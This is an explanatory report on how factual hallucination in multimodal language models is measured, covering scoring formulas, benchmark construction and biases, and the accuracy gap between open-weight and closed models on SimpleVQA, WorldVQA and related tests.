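# Factual hallucination in open-weight and closed multimodal language models: how it is measured, and whether training data or architecture explains the gap

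## How a multimodal model answers a factual question

A multimodal language model takes in images as well as text and writes text in reply. Examples include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT series and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. People ask these models about things in photographs, such as what species a bird is, who designed a building, or how old the company behind a logo is. The models often reply with confident but false claims about the world, which this report calls factual hallucinations. Closed models, which people can use only through the maker's own products, have usually made fewer of these errors than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. There are exceptions, and there are several competing explanations for the gap.

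Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks, "In which country is this glacier?" The right answer is Argentina. Neither the glacier's name nor the country's appears in the photograph, so unless the model can search the web, both must come from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same example.

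### From pixels to an answer

Most current models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language backbone. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes all three in enough detail to follow the glacier example through them.

The vision encoder cuts the photograph into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the rest of the picture. Together, the vectors represent something like "blue-white ice, vertical front, lake", but not in words. The connector, which in Qwen3-VL is a small two-layer network, then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the length the language backbone uses.

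The language backbone is a text model that holds nearly all the parameters. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters, of which roughly 400 million are in the vision encoder. A text model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors from the image enter the model's context just as word vectors do. The backbone runs the image and question together through a stack of layers, in which each position draws on information from earlier positions. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and if "Argentina" is by far the most probable, the model writes it.

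In this procedure, some token always gets the highest probability, whether or not the model learned a reliable link between this glacier and a country during training. The model does not look up the answer at any step.

Models differ in how they connect the vision encoder to the backbone. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the backbone. In what Venhoff and colleagues call cross-attention models, extra blocks inside the backbone read the encoder's output directly. Models also differ in when developers combine the parts. Developers build an adapter-based model by attaching a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text, and a native model by training on images and text together from the start.

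These labels are used loosely in practice. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes its model as native, but the joint training began from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a text model trained on 15 trillion tokens. On a strict reading, Kimi K2.5 is an adapter-based model with an extremely long period of joint training (about another 15 trillion tokens).

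### Recognition and recall

Venhoff and colleagues divide the glacier question into two steps, usually called recognition and recall. The model must first identify the entity in the image, "Perito Moreno Glacier", and then retrieve the fact about it, "Argentina". If a user types "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?", the question already names the entity, so the model only has to recall the fact.

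A model shown a photo of Perito Moreno Glacier, in Argentina, and asked which country it is in could wrongly answer "Chile" for two reasons. It might mistake the glacier for Grey Glacier, which is in Chile, and correctly recall that glacier's country. Or it might identify Perito Moreno but recall the wrong country. The user cannot tell from the answer which step failed. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *WorldVQA* with a company's founding date. A wrong date may mean that the model could not identify the logo or that it lacked the history. Both steps can also fail on the same question, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *VisualSimpleQA*. They therefore ask each question twice, once with the image and once in words that include the information the model should have got from the image.

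Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model can misidentify what is in an image and still answer correctly. For example, a model asked which country a pictured glacier is in might mistake Perito Moreno for Upsala Glacier and get the country right by luck, since both are in Argentina.

A model may fail to recall a fact because its backbone lacks the fact, or because the image doesn't trigger recall of a fact the backbone has. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to isolate the second case. They tested seven models on questions about everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. For each model, they kept a question only if the model could name the thing in the image and answer correctly when given both the image and the name. They discarded questions the model could answer from a meaningless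 image alone, such as random pixels, because it might have guessed the answers. The models were right 84.7% of the time on average when given the name and a meaningless image, but 42.1% of the time when given the real image without the name. One model, LLaVA, could answer a question about Stonehenge when the question named the monument, but not when only the picture identified it.

A model can recognise a thing and have the relevant fact in its parameters but still answer wrongly. It is less clear how far this applies to current models, because Ashok and colleagues tested an older generation (InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V), and Venhoff and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy in several newer ones. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss in other models to recognition happening too late in the layers to use facts stored in the early ones.

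### Factual and object hallucination

A model can also describe an image incorrectly without getting any fact about the world wrong. If it mentions a cruise ship in front of the glacier when the photograph shows no ship, that is object hallucination, because the description contradicts the image. Wrongly saying that the glacier is in Chile is factual hallucination.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, using different terms. They use "faithfulness" for errors that contradict the input, such as describing apples as peaches, and "factuality" for errors that contradict established knowledge, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids.

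The border is not sharp. Calling apples peaches and calling the Louvre the pyramids are both misnamings, and a wrong name for a bird could arguably go on either side. A workable test is what a person needs to catch the error. Anyone with ordinary vocabulary can catch the peaches or the missing ship by looking, but catching the wrong species of bird or the wrong country for a glacier takes knowledge that the picture does not show. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier tests of multimodal hallucination mostly checked whether objects were present and had the right attributes. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can name a glacier.

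### Where facts enter during training

Developers build a model in stages, and the two steps depend on different ones.

In text pretraining, the backbone learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Encyclopedias and travel guides often mention "Perito Moreno" near "Argentina", and training on them makes the model more likely to predict "Argentina" after "Perito Moreno". The model probably learns most of the facts it can recall at this stage. The vision encoder is pretrained separately on images with captions. In the method that OpenAI's CLIP made standard, training pulls each image's vector towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. If most glacier images are captioned with little more than the word "glacier", this training does little to teach the encoder to tell one glacier from another.

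A multimodal model learns to connect pictures with names during image-text pretraining. For Qwen3-VL, this training first updates only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens. All three parts then train together on about a trillion tokens, followed by roughly another 1.1 trillion with an emphasis on long documents and video. The Qwen team assembled part of this data to teach the model about entities in more than a dozen categories, including animals, plants, landmarks and food. Descriptions from a language model replace thin or generic captions. The mixture deliberately includes more examples of well-known entities, so the model sees a famous glacier more often than an obscure one, beyond the imbalance already present on the web.

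The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses to requests. Qwen3-VL's set has about 1.2 million examples, which is very small compared with two trillion tokens and leaves little room for new facts. Instruction tuning can still strongly affect the model's habits, such as whether it names a species or settles for "a bird", and whether it ever replies that it cannot tell. The Kimi Team used only text at this stage, so its model could not learn new pairings of image and name there. Some developers add distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can pick up both facts and mistakes this way.

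In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A score carries far less information than a page of text, so this is a poor way to teach a fact such as the location of a glacier. It can change which of several half-learned answers the model gives, and it can reward or discourage guessing. The Kimi Team's first visual tasks for reinforcement learning were counting and locating objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems that need the image. These tasks did not include naming rare things, although a later joint stage trains "knowledge" among other abilities.

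A model can also get facts after training, by using tools. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on examples of web searches so that it would look up unfamiliar entities, and a model that finds a fact this way does not need to recall it. Using tools raised Kimi K2.5's score on the image questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, from 21.3% to 39.8%, with no change to its parameters.

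### Open-weight, open-data and closed models

An open-weight model, such as Qwen3-VL or Kimi K2.5, is one whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download. An open-data model is an open-weight model whose training data is also public. A closed model, such as Gemini or GPT, is available only through its maker's product or programming interface.

Outsiders can learn little about a model's training data from its open weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. Training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, below the average of about 41 for all 13 companies.

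Open training data is rare, and a model's multimodal data can be open while the text used to train its language backbone is not. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) released weights, training code and the multimodal training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Two of the three versions use a Qwen3 language model as their backbone, and Alibaba has not published the text Qwen3 was trained on. The third uses the institute's own OLMo model, so its backbone is also fully open. In the glacier question, the fact about Argentina most likely comes from the backbone's training text, and for the Qwen-based versions nobody outside Alibaba can check whether that text mentioned the glacier.

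Many open-weight models are also commercial products. Kimi K2.5, for example, is available through a website, an app, an API and a coding tool as well as a download, according to its announcement. The distinction between open and closed models is therefore not the same as the one between amateur and professional models, or between free and paid ones.

The central difficulty with the comparison is that openness is a decision about release, and a decision about release cannot by itself cause an error. If Google published Gemini's weights tomorrow, the model would give the same answers as it does today. A plan to publish may influence earlier choices (a developer who wants people to run a model on their own machines has a reason to keep it small), but in that case it is the small size that affects the answers. The rankings fit this. On WorldVQA, which asks models to name what is in a picture,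 Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3%, about a point behind the closed Gemini 3 Pro and far ahead of the closed GPT-5.2 at 28.0%. The largest Qwen3-VL, also open-weight, scored 23.5%. (Moonshot built the test as well as Kimi K2.5.)

If open-weight models do make more factual errors on average, the cause must be something that tends to accompany openness. Closed and open-weight models can differ in training data, size, architecture, post-training and attached tools all at once, and the makers of closed models disclose little about most of these. The two groups are also not independent. Clark and colleagues observe that the strongest open-weight models either have private data or recipes or are trained on synthetic outputs from closed models, so an open-weight model may have learned some of what it knows from a closed one.

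There are four possible explanations for the gap between open-weight and closed models. The first is that closed models train on images and text that cover more entities, show each one with its name more often, and describe it more accurately. The second is that many open-weight models connect vision to language in a way that prevents them from using an image to retrieve facts stored in the language backbone. The third is that closed models have more parameters and so retain more facts about rare things. The fourth is that closed models are trained to decline more often when they are likely to be wrong, which reduces false answers without adding knowledge.

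## How factual hallucination is measured

In most tests of factual hallucination, the model answers a short question about an image, and a second language model, the judge, grades the reply against a reference answer. The judge usually picks from three grades taken from SimpleQA, a text-only test that OpenAI released in 2024.

### Three grades and five scores

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) grades a reply as correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A reply is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, and not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. For the Perito Moreno question, "Argentina" is correct and "I can't tell from the photograph" is not attempted. "Chile" is incorrect, and so is "possibly Chile, but I'm not sure". The incorrect grade therefore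 covers slightly more than factual hallucination as defined above, which requires a confident answer.

Benchmarks compute several scores from these grades, and the scores can rank the same two models differently. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. In the table, c, i and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted replies, and N is the total.

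| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | c / N | 45% | 40% |
| Correct given attempted (CGA) | c / (c + i) | 47% | 67% |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | 46 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + a) | 91% | 33% |
| Net index | 100 × (c − i) / N | −5 | +20 |

A is more accurate, but B does better on every other measure. A's higher accuracy might not reflect more knowledge. If B had guessed on the 40 questions it declined to answer and got six right, it would have been more accurate than A.

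The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and CGA, so a model needs to do well on both to get a high score. The last two scores come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a text-only test of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for replies that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8. With p partially correct replies, the net index (called the "Omniscience Index") is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) and the hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a).

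The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it is not the chance that a given answer is false. Any model that never abstains and never gives a partial answer has a hallucination rate of 100%, even if it gets 95 of 100 questions right. A model that abstains on everything has a rate of 0% and a net index of 0, and that index would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

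The scores also differ in how much they reward guessing. A guess never lowers plain accuracy. It raises the net index on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues describe a general version in which a wrong answer loses k points. A guess then raises the score on average if its chance of being right is above k / (k + 1), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. They also warn that the F-score always rewards guessing when the chance is above 50%. The formula implies an even lower threshold, half the model's current F-score. Model B, with an F-score of 50, would raise it on average with any guess that had more than a 25% chance of being right.

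The prompt affects measured hallucination rates as much as the formula does. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident. The WorldVQA prompt calls for as much detail as possible and does not mention abstaining. All but one of the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested abstained on fewer than 10% of questions. As a result, accuracy, CGA and F-score on WorldVQA are nearly equal for most models, and hallucination rates are close to 100%. Differences between these rates and those on AA-Omniscience would mostly reflect the different prompts.

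### Building SimpleVQA and WorldVQA

Two benchmarks supply much of the evidence on open-weight and closed multimodal models. The first, *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applies SimpleQA's approach to images, with 2,025 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It takes some questions from existing image benchmarks and bases others on pictures and facts found through search engines. Each question must have one undisputed answer that will not change, so it asks "which city?" rather than "where?". The image must be real and must not contain text that gives the answer away. GPT-4o rewrote the raw material into question-and-answer pairs, and two annotators checked each pair against at least two web sources. The final benchmark keeps 24% of the original 8,360 pairs.

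About a quarter of SimpleVQA's questions fall under logic and science, reading text, or counting and position, and a wrong answer to one of these is not necessarily a factual hallucination. The questions about factual knowledge mix recognition with recall. For example, to answer "In what year was the person in the image born?", a model must recognize the person and recall their birth year.

WorldVQA is narrower. Its 3,500 naming questions, about things such as birds, temples and phone models, test recognition and very little recall. Zhou and colleagues excluded questions that need arithmetic, reading or several steps, and rejected images with labels or watermarks. They also searched two large public collections, LAION and Common Crawl, for near-copies of each image. They replaced any image that had one, often with a screenshot from a video, so that a model could not answer by recognising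 a photograph it had already seen. This check cannot cover the private image collections of companies such as Google, or of Moonshot itself.

WorldVQA is also strict about detail. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise, "dog" is marked incorrect. SimpleQA's rules usually count a true but vague answer as not attempted, and AA-Omniscience's might count it as partially correct. Some of WorldVQA's "incorrect" answers are therefore true but vague. Zhou and colleagues report that models often gave general answers like "flower" in the nature and culture categories, so the error counts there probably overstate hallucination the most.

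The mix of languages in a benchmark also affects the comparison, because many leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers. On SimpleVQA's Chinese questions, the open-weight InternVL2.5-78B-MPO had a higher F-score than GPT-4o (53 against 50), but on the English questions it was well behind (41 against 48). A different mix could have reversed the two models' order. WorldVQA also mixes languages and is 36% Chinese.

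Both benchmarks use a model to grade answers. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and checked 160 of its grades by hand. They disagreed with three, or about 2%, but a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Jackson and colleagues considered the same model for their own test but chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades were closer to those of human graders. SimpleVQA used GPT-4o as the judge, and Cheng and colleagues describe no comparable check of its grades. GPT-4o also helped write and filter the questions, and it was one of the models ranked on the leaderboard.

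### Questions selected for difficulty

Both teams used specific models to filter out easy questions. Cheng and colleagues dropped any question that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Doubao-vision-pro and ERNIE-VL all answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues did the same with five unnamed models, then removed some of the easier questions that remained.

This kind of filter can lower the scores of the models it uses. Suppose three of the four filter models answer the same 100 questions correctly, and the fourth answers 80 of them correctly. The team drops the 80 that all four got right and keeps the other 20, on which the fourth model scores zero. An equally able outside model with different gaps in its knowledge might get 16 of those 20 right.

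Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own part in the filter can never raise its score if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. With random panels of eight models, this effect lowered scores by an average of 4.1 percentage points on a coding benchmark and 6.5 on the text benchmark MMLU. The loss shrank to about 0.4 points with 96 models and 1.0 with 64. Scoring the same models on a second set of answers, given to differently worded prompts, reduced the loss on the coding benchmark to about a third.

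SimpleVQA and WorldVQA used panels of fewer than eight models, which would suggest a larger adverse effect. But they dropped questions only when every filter model was right, while Li studied rules with a threshold of about half the panel. Nobody has measured the effect on either visual benchmark. SimpleVQA's filter probably makes closed models look somewhat worse than they are, because all four filter models were closed. The direction of the effect on WorldVQA is unknown.

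FACTS Parametric, a text test in Google's FACTS suite, is unsuitable for comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept only the questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer. They chose open-weight models so that the filter would not affect the closed models they meant to rank, and it works for that purpose.

Selecting for difficulty also tends to select flawed questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language datasets with 18 models. The rankings changed with the choice of filter model, and the surviving questions were disproportionately ones on which annotators disagreed. SimpleQA seems to show the same pattern. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of its questions were flawed. *SimpleQA Verified*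 (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA down to a harder and more varied subset, then removed about 12% of that subset because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The two teams used different criteria, so selection may not explain the whole increase.

WorldVQA's questions include 28% that none of the five filter models could answer. Zhou and colleagues had people review each of these a second time, which should have caught many of the bad questions. They also found that harder questions tend to involve rarer entities, as one would expect if the difficulty is real.

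### Makers, contestants and refusals

Moonshot made both WorldVQA and Kimi K2.5, which could favour its model without any cheating. The company's annotators drew the first entities from internal word lists, and if similar lists guided the collection of Kimi's training data, the test would favour Kimi. Zhou and colleagues also used Kimi and GPT models to suggest further entities, and Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each image supported its answer. The two highest-scoring models were therefore both used to build the test, but so were GPT models, and GPT-5.2 still scored far below both. Moonshot has published the questions and evaluation scripts, so others can rerun the test, but they cannot see what the internal lists contained. A similar result on a benchmark from an unconnected team would be better evidence for Kimi's position than a rerun.

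Makers of closed models often train them not to identify people in photographs, to protect privacy, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have named the person. Zhou and colleagues left the roughly 500 questions about notable people out of the overall score, which is based on the other 3,000 or so. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports scores for the notable people category only for open-weight models.

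SimpleVQA's overall scores include questions about people. Its people and emotions category makes up 14% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F-score was 30 in that category, compared with 51 overall. Refusals probably explain much of the difference. They lower accuracy and the F-score but don't affect CGA, so a reader who sees only SimpleVQA's overall accuracy could mistake refusals made under a privacy policy for a lack of knowledge.

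### Answering without the image, or with a search engine

A model may be able to answer a question from its text alone, without the picture. Cheng and colleagues tested this for SimpleVQA by giving eight models the questions without the images. Accuracy ranged from 2.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 10.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's score was low mostly because it declined 91% of the questions; it was right on 22% of those it attempted. DeepSeek-R1 attempted nearly two thirds of the questions. A model that guesses often can therefore probably answer at least 10% of the questions from the text alone.

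Guessing from the question's text is a modest problem for a benchmark on which good models score around 50%. It raises every model's score somewhat, and it distorts the comparison only to the extent that some models guess better than others. WorldVQA's questions are harder to guess from, because a question like "What bird is in the picture?" rules out very few answers.

Search could distort the comparison more, because it would affect mainly the closed models. Testers who run an open-weight model on their own machines know whether it has a search tool, but those who send questions to a closed model see only the reply and may not know whether it searched. Searching can raise scores substantially. On one set of two-step text questions in FACTS, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

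Haas and colleagues intend SimpleQA Verified for use without tools, and Jackson and colleagues give models no tools. It is less clear whether models could use search on the visual benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used the same prompts for every model and the makers' official settings, but do not state whether search was off. Cheng and colleagues list the access points they used for SimpleVQA, including Baidu's consumer chatbot site for ERNIE-VL and a public demonstration page for Qwen-Max. A consumer chatbot is more likely to search on its own than a programming interface, where the developer normally has to switch search on.

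There is no evidence that hidden search inflated the published scores, and it could not easily have inflated those on WorldVQA. A text search helps once the model has a name to search for, but on WorldVQA the name is the answer, so the model would need to search by image. Testers can check for hidden search by asking about events after the model's training ended. A model that consistently answers these questions correctly is almost certainly looking up the answers.

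### When a difference is too small to count

Even a perfectly fair benchmark is only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model has accuracy p on N independent questions, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4% on WorldVQA and Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3%. With 3,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. For the difference between two independent scores, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 1.3 points and a margin of about ±2.5. The observed difference of 1.1 points is well inside it. Kimi K2.5's lead of 22.8 points over the largest Qwen3-VL, by contrast, is about 19 standard errors.

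The two models answered the same questions, so their scores are not really independent. A paired test, which counts only the questions that exactly one model got right, can therefore detect smaller differences. Even so, a 1.1-point gap would be significant only if such questions made up less than about 9% of the total. That seems unlikely for two separately trained models that get more than half the questions wrong, especially as Gemini does better on nature and Kimi on sports. Near-ties like this are common at the top of leaderboards. Li cites an analysis of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in which exact paired tests found no significant difference between any two neighbouring entries in the top thirty.

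Scores for single categories are much less certain. WorldVQA has only about 142 sports questions, so Kimi's 5-point lead over Gemini in that category has a margin of error of roughly ±11 points.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a model that has learned one list of dates might get most of them right. Such clusters make the real margin wider than the formula implies. The formula also doesn't cover mistakes by the judge or in the reference answers, which do not shrink as the number of questions grows.

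### Object-hallucination tests and newer benchmarks

The older and more widely used tests cover only object hallucination. POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an everyday photograph, and CHAIR checks a model's caption for objects that are not in the image.

KnowHal, by Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), tests object and factual hallucination on the same images. It has 1,800 images of different entities, each with questions about what the entity is, what it looks like, how it relates to other things in the picture, and some fact about it from Wikipedia. Each question is paired with a version that contains a false premise, which the model should reject. Nearly every model did worst on the factual questions, so a test that covers only what is visible would have missed the largest weakness. The judge that scored the replies agreed with people on 94.3% of a sample of 300, so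 Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

KnowHal's summary measure, the Hallucination Proneness Score, needs even more caution. It is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls from the ordinary questions to their false-premise versions. InternVL3.5-14B did worse than Kimi K2.5 on both sets, but it has the better proneness score (42 against 47, where lower is better) because its accuracy started lower. Despite the similar names, this score and AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measure quite different things.

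Several other tests use more complex questions. *M³-VQA* (2026) has questions about several entities in one image that require a chain of facts. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) uses questions that still require the image after the model has identified the entity. *WorldBench* (2026) has 2,000 questions on a wide range of images, each of which at least one leading model got wrong, so it may share the filtering problem. The questions in these tests are closer to what users ask, but they are less useful for finding the cause of an error, which could be recognition, recall or reasoning.

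FACTS Multimodal, the image test in Google's suite, grades longer replies to about 1,500 questions and keeps just over half of the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. For each question, people write a list of essential and non-essential facts. A reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, common knowledge or the image. In one clear factual hallucination, a model shown a butterfly of the genus *Racta* called it *Thymelicus* and placed it in Europe instead of South America. In a different example, a model described a mural correctly but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. The accuracy score therefore mixes factual hallucination with errors about what is visible.

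Long replies are also harder to grade. Human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions flagged by the FACTS judge. The published results have 95% margins of error of around ±3.5 points for most models. They cover only closed models, so they cannot show how far behind open-weight models are.

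## How large the gap is

Researchers have compared closed and open-weight models on the same visual questions in SimpleVQA, WorldVQA and Alibaba's Chinese-language *ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *ChineseSimpleVQA* has two questions for each of 1,100 images, most of them from Chinese Wikipedia's picture of the day. Models must name the thing shown for the recognition question and give a fact that depends on its identity for the final question.

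The table gives accuracy in percent. Each mean is a simple average over the models in that test. The last two rows come from tables published by makers of open-weight models, and those tables include only a few competing models.

| Test and date | Best closed | Best open-weight | Closed mean (range; models) | Open-weight mean (range; models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleVQA, early 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 52.8 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 49.4 | 40.1 (25–53; 8) | 40.8 (31–49; 10) |
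| ChineseSimpleVQA, 2025, final questions | o1-preview, 68.8 | Qwen2-VL-72B, 50.6 | 56.6 (32–69; 13) | 31.5 (8–51; 22) |
| WorldVQA, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 47.4 | Kimi K2.5, 46.3 | 29.1 (19–47; 10) | 22.2 (12–46; 6) |
| SimpleVQA, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 73.2 | Kimi K2.5, 71.2 | 64.9 (56–73; 3) | 66.5 (61–71; 3) |
| WorldVQA ForceAnswer, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 56.7 | Kimi K3, 51.0 | 44.0 (39–57; 4) | 51.0 (one model) |

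The best closed model leads in every row, by 1 to 18 points, but closed models don't always have the higher average. On SimpleVQA, the open-weight average was slightly higher in both years.

### The 2025 scores

The models in the first two rows are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. On SimpleVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-72B came second, 3.4 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, a gap barely larger than the margin of error of about 3.1 points. It was slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (48.5%) and GPT-4o (47.2%). The closed average is so low because two closed models, Qwen-Max and a version of ByteDance's Doubao, scored only 25.4%, below every open-weight model in the test.

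The gap was much larger on ChineseSimpleVQA. o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was 18 points ahead of the best open-weight model in accuracy and 20 points ahead in F-score. It answered 25% of the final questions wrong, compared with 47% for Qwen2-VL-72B. On the recognition questions, the accuracy gap was wider, at 79% against 48%.

The 25-point difference between the group averages on ChineseSimpleVQA is misleading, though, because half of the 22 open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and some have as few as half a billion. The five with at least 70 billion average 44%, which is 12 points below the closed models' average.

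It is harder to explain why the same models rank differently on the two tests. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 2 points ahead of GPT-4o on SimpleVQA and 10 points behind it on the final questions of ChineseSimpleVQA. Being tested in Chinese should have helped Qwen, if anything, and so should the filtering, since Gu and colleagues dropped questions that four closed models, including GPT-4o, all answered correctly. GPT-4o graded the answers, but that probably isn't the reason either, because the ranking stayed the same when Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them. The choice of questions must matter a good deal, and a gap measured on one benchmark may not hold on another.

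### The spread within each group

On WorldVQA, the closed models averaged about 29% and the open-weight models about 22%. This 7-point gap is small compared with the differences within each group. Among the closed models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17 points higher than the same company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among open-weight models, Moonshot made both the best (Kimi K2.5, 46.3%) and the worst (the much smaller Kimi-VL-16B-A3B, 12.0%).

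When each of the ten closed models is compared with each of the six open-weight models, the closed model scores higher in 46 of the 60 pairs (77%). Still, whether a model is open or closed is only a weak guide to its score, accounting for about 10% of the variance in the 16 scores. The largest Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, scores 23.5%, higher than four of the closed models.

The open-weight average covers only six models, so it depends heavily on which ones are included. Without Kimi K2.5, it falls from 22% to 17%, and the gap grows from 7 points to 12. Leaving out the two small models, Kimi-VL-16B-A3B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, instead raises the open-weight average to 27% and shrinks the gap to about 2 points. There is a case for leaving them out, because Zhou and colleagues did not test small closed models such as GPT-5-mini. Removing Gemini 3 Pro lowers the closed average by only 2 points.

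Most of the open-weight models in this test hallucinate more than the closed ones, but Kimi K2.5 is an exception. It answered 51.6% of the questions incorrectly, effectively tying with Gemini 3 Pro at 52.0%. Any explanation of the gap also has to account for the 23-point difference between Kimi K2.5 and the largest Qwen3-VL, both of which are open-weight.

### Subjects and languages

SimpleVQA provides little evidence that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models depends on language. On the English questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both had 50.7% accuracy. On the Chinese questions, Gemini had 54.8% and the best open-weight model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, had 51.7%. With about 1,000 questions in each language, that 3-point difference is within the margin of error.

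Language made a much larger difference between developers. These models are from both groups:

| Model | Release | Chinese half | English half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-vision-pro-128k (ByteDance) | Closed | 51.1 | 28.5 |
| ERNIE-VL (Baidu) | Closed | 54.0 | 40.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | Open-weight | 51.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 48.7 | 45.7 |
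| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 48.0 | 49.2 |

Three of the four Chinese models did far worse in English than in Chinese, and two of those three are closed. The English questions are not translations of the Chinese ones and may be harder, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because GPT-4o and Claude lost less than the other models. An older InternVL model built on Meta's Llama 3 did slightly better in English (37%) than in Chinese (34%).

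The gap also varies by subject. Cheng and colleagues report F-scores for nine subject areas, and the largest lead for a closed model is in film, television and media, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71 and the best open-weight model scored 54. The lead was specific to Gemini, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 50 or below. Gemini also scored 55 on questions about people, where no other model scored above 41, possibly because it declined less often to name actors. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had the highest score on contemporary society and on places and buildings.

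On WorldVQA, the gap between the average scores of open-weight and closed models was smallest for places (5 points) and largest for brands (10) and sports (15), although the sports category is small. The largest Qwen3-VL scored about a point higher than GPT-4o overall, but GPT-4o led by 13 points on brands and 18 on sports.

This might have more to do with where a model was developed than with whether it is open. ByteDance's closed Seed-1.5-vision-pro scored far higher than GPT-4o overall (35% against 22%) but slightly lower on both brands and sports. Kimi K2.5 is an exception, scoring highest of all models in both categories. Separate scores for Chinese and English questions would help settle the point, but Zhou and colleagues do not give them.

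### Scores from 2026

A comparison is like for like if the models get the same questions, prompt and tools, and the same judge scores their answers. Scores in a single table usually come closer to this than scores reported separately by different developers.

In February 2026, Qwen published SimpleVQA scores in the model card for Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.2%, Kimi K2.5 71.2%, Qwen3.5 67.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 65.7%, the largest Qwen3-VL 61.3% and GPT-5.2 55.8%. Gemini's 2-point lead over Kimi is within the margin of error. A team with no connection to Moonshot made SimpleVQA, so Moonshot's choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain Kimi's near-tie with Gemini on WorldVQA. But Qwen didn't state who ran each model, so the Kimi score could be Moonshot's own.

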